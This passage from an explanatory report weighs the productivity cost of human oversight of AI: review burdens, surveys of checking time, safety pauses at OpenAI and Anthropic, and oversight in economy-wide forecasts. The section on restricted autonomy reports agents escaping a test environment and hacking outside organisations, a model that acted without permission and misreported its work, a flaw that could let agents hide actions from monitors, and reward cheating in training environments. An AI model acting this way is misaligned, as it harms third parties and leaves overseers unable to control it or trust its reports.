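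Cheaper computing does not reduce the time a person needs to understand an alert, and cheaper agents could increase the total time spent on review. If the company ran ten times as many agents and the flag rate fell tenfold, reviewers would still spend 83 hours a day on false alarms. The review cost per action would be ten times lower, but hiring and scheduling the reviewers would be no easier.

Maintaining a sandbox also takes human time. AI can help write the settings, but a person still has to decide how much access is acceptable. The most consequential actions still need human review too. Even after making auto mode the default, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

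## Firms' records and workers' surveys

Software companies log every change to their code, including who reviewed it and how long it waited for review. These logs cover review by colleagues, which trials usually leave out, and they show what happens when a whole company adopts AI. Surveys cover a wider range of office work, but they depend on what workers remember.

### A company that doubled its output

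In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (submitted code changes) merged into the main code per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

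The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may not be due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, they linked a 1.46-fold gain to AI use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18% from adopting AI, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

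He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, encouraged experiments and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. METR's developers, who were slower with AI, also worked on large, mature projects. An observational study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, cited by He and colleagues, found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when engineers used AI most.

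The extra output was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure comes to about $37 for each of the 23 additional pull requests a month, not counting anyone's time.

### Where the extra review went

The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, because it also had more developers. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows what happened to the workload:

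| Human review received | Before the target | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9× |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9× |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |

Reviewers did more work in total, but most of the increase was in approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it silently, so the number of comments is only a rough guide to attention. Automated AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically.

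When waiting times at the company peaked in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. This figure fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the increase to a peak of 114, and it was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because the company sent fewer changes through human review, which was slower.

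AI-written pull requests also took longer to review. Compared with other work by the same developer in the same month, and after adjusting for size, they waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took about 20% longer to merge. They received 9% more human comments but did not need more rounds of revision. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, so the comparison may partly reflect the kind of work developers gave to AI.

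He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Because volume also tripled, roughly five times as many pull requests went unmerged, though some of those from April may still have been open when the data ended. Even a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when reviewers have become less strict.

Data from after merging are more informative. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After AI-written work, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been more active overall rather than spending more of their effort on repairs. These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but not security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain.

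### The gain under the old review standard

The doubling of output already accounts for some of the oversight time that trials miss. Most reviewers at the company were presumably developers, so reviewing a colleague's code took time away from their own. The company-wide average therefore reflects the time people spent on review, but not the time needed for the review they stopped doing.

To keep the old rate of 39%, reviewers would have had to comment on about 121 pull requests, instead of 65, for every 100 submitted before the target. Nobody recorded how long reviews took, so any estimate of the effect on output rests on assumptions. If commented reviews used 10% of developers' time in early 2025, and a developer's output is proportional to the time left over, restoring the old rate would reduce the gain from 2.09-fold to about 1.9-fold. If those reviews used 20%, the gain would fall to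 about 1.75-fold.

The true reduction could be larger, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and longer changes take longer to read. Delays would have grown too. Still, under these assumptions most of the gain would remain after a return to the old standard. For a forecaster, the larger correction is probably from 2.09 to 1.46, which concerns how much of the increase AI caused.

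### From written code to released software

Developers still have to turn merged code into a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how their public work changed over the next 30 weeks.

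The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task away and return with a finished pull request. A commit, in the table below, is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version that people can install. The figures are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption:

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
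|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

(Totals use unrounded figures.)

The widely quoted comparison between 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases comes from the last column. It exaggerates the gap a little, because the figure for commits includes autonomous agents and the one for releases does not. Without the agents, commits rose by 145%. The totals also add up effects on different groups of developers, so they don't describe any one person who adopted all three tools.

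The release figures also cover a narrower group. Demirer and colleagues measured percentage changes, so they had to leave out anyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption. For agents, this left about 14,000 of the 121,000 cases behind the commit figures. People who publish releases are probably more active than average, and supervised agents raised commits by only 62% among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% among the least active. Some of the apparent loss between commits and releases may therefore come from comparing different people, but this is unlikely to explain all of it, since the same decline appeared across levels of activity.

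Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

They chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results for autocomplete, which multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that input, the formula gives a 1.54-fold increase in files changed, close to the measured 1.51. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise that factor only to 1.59. After the remaining stages, releases would rise by about 9%. Agents did better, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

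The formula adapts the argument behind Amdahl's law, treating human effort as the part that does not speed up. Human effort in the model includes design and coordination as well as review, and the model assumes that AI output is useless until a person reviews it. A good fit therefore doesn't show that review is what holds releases back.

### Whether review explains the gap

In the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood calls human bottlenecks "the culprit". Demirer and colleagues also blame bottlenecks at the stages people still handle, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They inferred this from how the gains shrink from stage to stage, and did not measure how long anyone spent on review.

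Colleagues normally review code after a developer opens a pull request. With autocomplete, pull requests rose by 11% and releases by 10%, so almost none of the gain was lost after that point. The loss came earlier, when developers turned lines of code into commits and pull requests. Their own checking may explain some of it, but review by colleagues cannot. With supervised agents, pull requests rose by 65% but releases by only 20%, so review by colleagues could explain more of the loss.

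A gap could also appear if developers split the same work into smaller submissions, but the evidence is mostly against this. Demirer and colleagues found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew longer, and the share with ten lines or fewer dropped from 31% to 22%. However, AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job, so each submission could contain less work even as its line count grew. The number of files per pull request stayed about the same, which suggests that any splitting was limited.

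Weak demand is harder to rule out. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in app stores and measured how much people used them in their first three months. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps did not rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps were worse or users had no attention to spare for them, and the data cannot distinguish the two. Weak demand would explain why more software did not lead to more use, but it would explain the small rise in releases only if developers held work back because they expected few users.

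Slow release processes may be the strongest rival explanation. If a team publishes a new version every month, it can put three times as much work into each one and a count of releases would show no gain. The effect of supervised agents on releases built up gradually, as expected if finished work waits for the next version, and 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it. To test this, researchers would have to measure what each release contains.

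Demirer told Eastwood that human bottlenecks also include technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI is bad at them. The company's records are better evidence that review in particular can limit output, because they show that the queue lengthened as volume rose and shortened when more code skipped human review. But the company also made other changes over those months, and it had no comparable team that kept the old review rules.

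The two studies differ on why the gains grew over time, which matters for extrapolating them. He and colleagues link the growth to each developer's accumulated use of AI, though they could not separate this from the effect of better models. Demirer and colleagues attribute it mainly to better models, because the effect among early users of Claude Code jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

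### Supervised research at AI companies

AI developers publish some records of how much their own research still depends on people. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, but the headline figure does not include their time. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work.

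The gain from handing work to AI depends on how long supervision takes. Suppose the 26% measures work by the time people would have needed to do it. Handing over that share would let the same staff finish everything 1.35 times as fast if supervision took no time, but 1.15 times as fast if it took half as long as doing the work. AI also helps with the rest of the research, so neither number is an estimate of Anthropic's overall speed.

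OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system. The news site Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This figure leaves out failed tasks, on which people may also have spent time. It also counts interventions rather than the minutes they took, so a researcher who answered one question counts the same as one who rewrote half the code.

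Both companies have an interest in showing progress, so they have little reason to exaggerate how much help their systems need. OpenAI's figure is therefore more believable as a minimum than as a precise rate. Forecasters cannot use either figure to work out how many hours of oversight to subtract, which matters most for predictions about how soon AI will speed up its own development.

### Surveys of checking and rework

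Three surveys estimate the time office workers lose to checking and repairing AI output. The software company Workday published *Beyond Productivity* in January 2026. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab wrote in the Harvard Business Review about "workslop", their word for AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The document software company Foxit published its survey in 2026.

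| Survey | Sample | What respondents estimated | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3,200 employees and leaders | Time saved with AI, and time spent correcting, rewriting or checking its output | About 37% of the time saved went to rework | Personnel and finance software, including AI agents |
| BetterUp and Stanford | 1,150 full-time US desk workers | Whether they had received workslop in the past month, and how long they spent dealing with it | 40% had received some, at a cost of nearly two hours per incident | Coaching for employees and managers |
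| Foxit | 400 executives and 1,000 other desk workers in the US and UK | Weekly time saved with AI, and weekly time spent checking it | Executives gained a net 16 minutes a week and other users lost 14 | PDF and document software with AI features |

Each sponsor sells something it can present as a remedy. Workday offers tools for training staff, BetterUp coaches people to work together better, and Foxit sells AI for documents. This gives the sponsors a reason to ask about problems and to publicise the most striking result, though it doesn't make the answers false.

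The workslop figures look smaller when averaged over all workers. If each affected worker received one incident a month, the time lost would average about 46 minutes per worker per month, or 11 minutes a week. The real average could be several times higher, because some people receive workslop often. Recipients also had to guess whether AI had produced the work. Colleagues sent one another poor reports before AI existed, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show how much of the lost time is new.

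This survey does cover a cost that the other two mostly miss. Workday and Foxit asked about respondents' own use of AI, but with workslop the recipient has to do the checking. The sender may honestly report that AI saved an hour, even if the recipient then lost two.

Foxit's results depend on small differences between large estimates. Executives said that AI saved them 4 hours 36 minutes a week and that checking took 4 hours 20 minutes. Other users put the saving at 3 hours 36 minutes and the checking at 3 hours 50 minutes. If checking actually took both groups a tenth less time than they reported, the executives' net gain would rise from 16 minutes to 42, and the other users' net loss of 14 minutes would become a gain of 9.

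Subtracting checking time from reported savings may also count the checking twice, because respondents may already have deducted it when estimating how much time AI saves them. If so, executives would gain more than four and a half hours a week instead of 16 minutes. Workday's 37% would have the same problem if respondents reported savings net of rework.

### Why recalled hours are weak evidence

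People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. They were estimating the effect on work they had recently finished and timed, whereas survey respondents usually have to reconstruct a typical week from memory.

METR's developers were wrong by 39 percentage points, and an error of that size would far exceed Foxit's result of 16 minutes, which is less than 1% of a 40-hour week. Office workers in 2026 may misjudge by a different amount, but the trial shows that even the direction of a self-reported effect can be wrong.

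Workers could also overestimate or underestimate the time they spend checking AI output. They may remember an afternoon spent checking a badly wrong report and forget dozens of ten-second glances. Some of the time spent reading an AI draft goes to learning what is in it, which they might have had to do anyway. No trial has compared recalled checking time with measured time in the same way.

Workday's estimate that 37% of the time saved with AI is lost to rework still holds if people overstate savings and rework by the same proportion. But the developers in METR's study overestimated the benefit of AI. If workers in general do the same but judge rework accurately, the true share is above 37%.

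### Where the records and surveys agree and clash

The records and surveys both show that AI moves work to people other than the person using it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer faced twice as many pull requests. In the BetterUp survey, the burden fell on the people who received the AI user's work. A forecast based only on the time that AI users save would omit this added work for others.

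Firms' records and workers' surveys differ on how much oversight reduces the gains from AI. Workday's respondents lost a little over a third of the time AI saved them to rework, while Foxit's executives lost 94% to checking and its other users lost 106%. Company records show output rising sharply. Part of the difference comes from the type of work, since many office documents lack the automatic tests that software has. Part comes from how output is measured, because doubling the number of pull requests may not double the amount of useful work.

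The survey and the company's records also differ on whether people check more when AI produces more. Survey respondents described hours of checking each week. The company's records show that reviewers commented on about as many pull requests as before and let the rest through with a silent approval, an automated review or both. If other firms do the same, their measured oversight costs will stay low because they have cut back on oversight, and a forecaster could wrongly conclude that oversight costs little.

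None of this evidence separates safety oversight from quality checking. A reviewer's comment in the company's records might concern a slow function or a leaked password, and He and colleagues did not sort comments by purpose. The survey questions covered errors, rewriting and poor work, so the hours workers reported were probably spent mostly on quality checking. OpenAI's count of interventions could include both correcting an experiment and stopping an unauthorised action. Companies could partly separate the two kinds of oversight by having reviewers record why they rejected or changed something.

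## Costs of restricted autonomy and delay

Company logs and surveys cover work that people did with AI, but not work that AI systems weren't allowed to do, or models that reached users late or not at all. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed a good deal of such work for safety reasons. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Most of the details for the spring and summer come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (all 2026).

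| Company and time | What it gave up | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | At least ten days, until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, from September | Most users' access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity features | No date given for general access |
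| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| Anthropic, from April | Normal work of about 150 product engineers | Until early summer for most teams |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, August | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
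| Anthropic, November | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Neither company put a monetary value on any of these measures. The delays to training and release are part of what Leike called the time-to-deployment tax, while the limits on GPT-6 Astra are oversight costs that users bear.

### OpenAI's pauses and limits

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped much of the research in which its frontier models could run code or use the internet, and checked each piece of work before letting it resume. The two-week pause covered only some of its frontier training, so OpenAI probably lost less than two weeks of research. Smaller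 training runs and tests then went ahead under stricter controls, while OpenAI kept its largest run on hold. That hold may have lasted more than five weeks, but OpenAI didn't say when it began.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", but it gave a figure only for monitoring, which it estimated at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous weapons questions add about 1%. OpenAI's system also has AI investigators examine the whole sequence of actions when its quick detectors find something suspicious.

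If the number of computers is fixed, a 20% overhead leaves 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of the computing for the work itself. The lost work would equal a complete two-week stop every 12 weeks, or nearly nine weeks a year. The real loss is smaller because reinforcement learning also needs computing that isn't inference. OpenAI could still lose more work to permanent monitoring than to the pause reported in the news.

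The September pause began after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this exposed a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites rely on, and that Brotli's developers released a fix. The fix also helped companies unconnected to OpenAI, and estimates of OpenAI's lost revenue would not include that benefit.

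Users bear more of the burden of the limits on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave its advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers first, so other security teams have had to look for flaws in their own systems with weaker tools. The company also warned that its safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If a check pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI did not say how often it expected these interruptions.

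GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have been more useful in some ways than the model before it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. But it sometimes went ahead without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a "trade-off". Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) gives 17 November as the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra, so users waited between two and seven weeks longer for an upgrade. They lost those few weeks with a somewhat more persistent model, but avoided the trouble it would have caused.

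### Anthropic's pauses and reassigned staff

Anthropic's largest effort of the spring, the April freeze, came before the July incidents. The company had been producing training environments, the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Some let the model earn rewards by cheating, which is a safety problem, but others were just broken. Fixing a broken task improves the model regardless of safety concerns, so only part of that month counts as alignment tax.

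The same is true of the 150 engineers, who worked on security, reliability and privacy while product teams paused most new features. A company growing that fast would have needed some of this work anyway. The pause in outside cybersecurity tests was a different kind of loss because it reduced what Anthropic knew about how dangerous its models were, rather than what it could sell.

In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays",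 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but gave no amount.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Unlike a single pause, these waits would recur. If a company trained such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up 8% of the time between models, and a 60-to-90-day wait would take up between a third and a half. The model could do other work during the wait.

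### Putting a price on a delay

The cost of reassigned staff is the easiest to estimate. If each of the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on the new work, the total was about $19 million. The features they would otherwise have built could be worth far more or less than that.

For a delayed model, the estimate depends mainly on what competitors do. Suppose a new model would add $100 million a week to profits for a year, until a newer one replaced it. These invented figures give three possible costs for a six-week delay:

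| What happens after the delay | Lost profit |
|---|---|
| Every later model, including rivals', also comes six weeks later | $60 million |
| The newer model arrives on its original date | $600 million |
| The same, and rivals take customers worth $20 million a week for a year | $1.64 billion |

In the first case, the company still sells the model for a full year and loses only the interest, at 10% a year, on $5.2 billion of profit. In the second, it loses six weeks of sales. The highest estimate is 27 times the lowest, although all three start from the same weekly profit. An outsider would also have to guess the weekly profit and whether the idle computers did other useful work. Even the company can't observe which customers would have stayed if it had released the model on time.

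Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News put the company's value at about $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $200 billion. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the business. But rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the previous weekend, so the rise doesn't measure the value of the delay.

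A forecast of productivity gains should count users' losses from delay rather than the developer's. If a new model would save 6% of working hours where the old one saves 5%, a six-week delay means users lose about 0.12% of a year's working hours. That loss is small if the delay happens once, but if every new model took 32 weeks to arrive instead of 26, progress would slow to 81% of its former speed and the loss would grow each year.

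### The cost of too little oversight

Hugging Face and the other victims had no say in how closely OpenAI watched its agents. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that another OpenAI model got into an Australian health-system database. Other developers had similar cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, Google's hacked three companies and Meta's hacked one.

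Public accounts of these incidents give no total for the damage. If each of the 100 organisations spent 200 hours investigating at $100 an hour, the total would be $2 million, or $20 million if they spent ten times as long. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, but they exclude any harm to people whose private data the agents exposed and the loss of trust in the organisations that held it.

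The argument for expensive pauses therefore depends mostly on preventing something worse. Amodei warned in September that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If such an attack caused $300 billion in damage, even the $1.64 billion delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of the attack by more than about half a percentage point. Amodei's figure is a prediction, however, and nobody knows how much a six-week delay changes the odds. The developer also pays for the delay while others would suffer most of the damage, which economic models describe as a problem of external costs.

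Some of the developers' own losses also came from weak oversight. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it did not apply them to the research work involved. Doing so would have cost money, but probably less than stopping the work and rebuilding the research systems in a hurry. The summer pause is therefore better counted as a cost of the incident than of oversight, and a forecast that counted it as both would subtract it twice.

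However, more spending does not guarantee more protection. Anthropic's spring security effort missed the tests that outside companies ran on its models, and its three break-ins happened in those tests. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that their pilot review earlier in 2026 had found a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this.

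### How competition affects willingness to pay

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. It replaced the fixed limits that would have triggered a pause with public risk reports and safety plans, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem", in which a company that stops for safety falls behind those that carry on. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, allowing itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

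The invented figures for a six-week delay show why companies want their competitors to delay too. A shared delay costs each company $60 million, while a company that delays alone could lose $1.64 billion. If the delay is worth $200 million to a company in avoided accidents and lawsuits, it will agree to a shared delay but refuse to delay alone. This assumes that customers have no other suppliers and that the companies can legally make such an agreement.

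Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He put the US lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. A six-week delay also means giving up more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

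OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in 2026, even though neither could be sure the other would. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its training, while Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic delayed its next model and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Competition seems to limit how long companies pause more than whether they pause. The pauses lasted weeks, and customers could keep using the models already on sale.

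Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does, but argues that it doesn't always and that some of its choices were forced.

### "An extra year or two"

Amodei proposed a much longer delay in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if researchers used it to improve alignment. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their work. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China. He calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

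A delay of a year or more would cost far more than any pause so far. Suppose more capable models would raise output by 2% immediately on release in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as the United States. A one-year delay would then cost $600 billion. The true loss would probably be smaller because new tools spread slowly, and Rodriguez points out that people could keep finding new uses for existing models. But preventing one attack that would do $300 billion of damage would not justify losing $600 billion, even if the attack were otherwise certain. A delay of a year or more would be justified only if the loss were much smaller or the danger much worse, such as people permanently losing control of AI.

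President Trump rejected the idea because he sees AI as a race with one winner. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If they are right, a delay that let China overtake the United States would do far more harm than a year or two of lost productivity. Amodei shares part of this worry and wants tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China.

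China's response suggests that those controls make an agreement harder to reach. President Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two countries. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the other country speeds up to overtake it. In the model, this danger ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing incident information with China might reduce the danger more than export controls would.

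Other critics doubt that anyone could enforce a slowdown. Satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Outside evaluators could help monitor companies that admit them, but not a secret project in another country. Sceptics also suspect that leading companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei could be right about the danger even if he benefits from such rules, but that possible benefit is a reason to look closely at which companies a particular rule would burden.

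### Official estimates of human-oversight costs

The European Commission estimated the cost of human oversight in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission expected an organisation using one of these systems to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time oversight takes. It also expected suppliers to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the Act's requirements for an average system priced at €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification.

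Oversight costs 3% to 5% of the system's price each year, which would pay for two and a half to four hours of a person's time each week at €40 an hour. That might be enough to check occasionally on a system that ranks job applications, but not to supervise agents closely. At the same rate, the hypothetical company whose reviewers spend 83 hours a day on false alarms would pay about €1.2 million a year for that time. The Commission's figures are assumptions, because it made its estimate before agents were common and before any company had complied with the law.

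Better data will take time because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. A European forecast that ends before December 2027 should not subtract the cost of these duties, but it should still subtract the cost of oversight that firms adopt voluntarily.

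## Whether economy-wide productivity forecasts deduct oversight

Most forecasts of AI's effect on a whole economy start from the time it saves on individual tasks. If those savings leave out an oversight cost, the forecast does too, unless the forecaster subtracts it later. The best-documented forecasts don't deduct oversight separately, but several include part of the cost because their savings come from studies that counted the time workers spent checking.

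### How task savings become a forecast

Forecasters usually add up the savings with Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. It states that a small cost saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the saving multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. For AI, this gives

gain in productivity = sum over all tasks of (task's share of the economy × cost saving on the task).

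Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to reach one of the lowest estimates. He assumed that about 20% of the economy's work was exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do nearly all of it, and that firms would find AI worth using for 23% of that work, or 4.6% of the economy. Studies of workers using AI suggested a labour saving of 27%, or about 14.4% of a task's total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise of about 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

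Oversight costs could enter this calculation in several places. Checking by the user reduces the saving on a task. If checking is expensive, fewer tasks are worth giving to AI, which also lowers the 23%. A rule that bars AI from a task removes that task from the exposed share.

Review by colleagues is easier to miss because it belongs to a different task, often in someone else's job, where it should be counted as a negative saving. Suppose that reviewing other people's work makes up 2% of the economy and AI makes it take 50% longer. Productivity would then fall by about 1%, which would more than cancel the gain Acemoglu forecasts. These figures are invented, but they show why a forecaster can't assume that AI has no effect on the tasks it doesn't speed up.

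### Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year

In a November 2025 research note, Anthropic published a much higher estimate, based on 100,000 conversations between users and its AI model Claude. Claude itself read the anonymised transcripts and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. It estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and cost $55 in wages, and that AI saved about 80% of the time.

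Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. It weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all US wages. It counted no saving for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. It estimated that US labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster for ten years, roughly doubling its recent growth rate, with software developers contributing 19% of the gain. This assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within the decade and that the models never improve. Anthropic presented the estimate as an exercise, not a prediction.

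Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, and an 80% saving is not small. Anthropic therefore measured each gain as a logarithm:

gain on a task = ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI).

A task that falls from 60 minutes to 12 has a gain of ln 5, or 1.61. If AI cut the time by 80% on tasks that account for about 11% of wages and saved nothing on the rest, labour productivity would rise by 11% × 1.61, or 18%, over ten years. This simplifies the calculation behind Anthropic's figure of 1.8 points a year, in which savings varied from task to task.

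Anthropic acknowledged that it could not count the time people spend outside the conversation, including time spent validating Claude's work. It also missed time spent refining a draft elsewhere or returning to the job in a later session. Claude's estimates may include checking done inside the conversation, as when a user reads an answer and asks for a correction, but they can't include a colleague's review.

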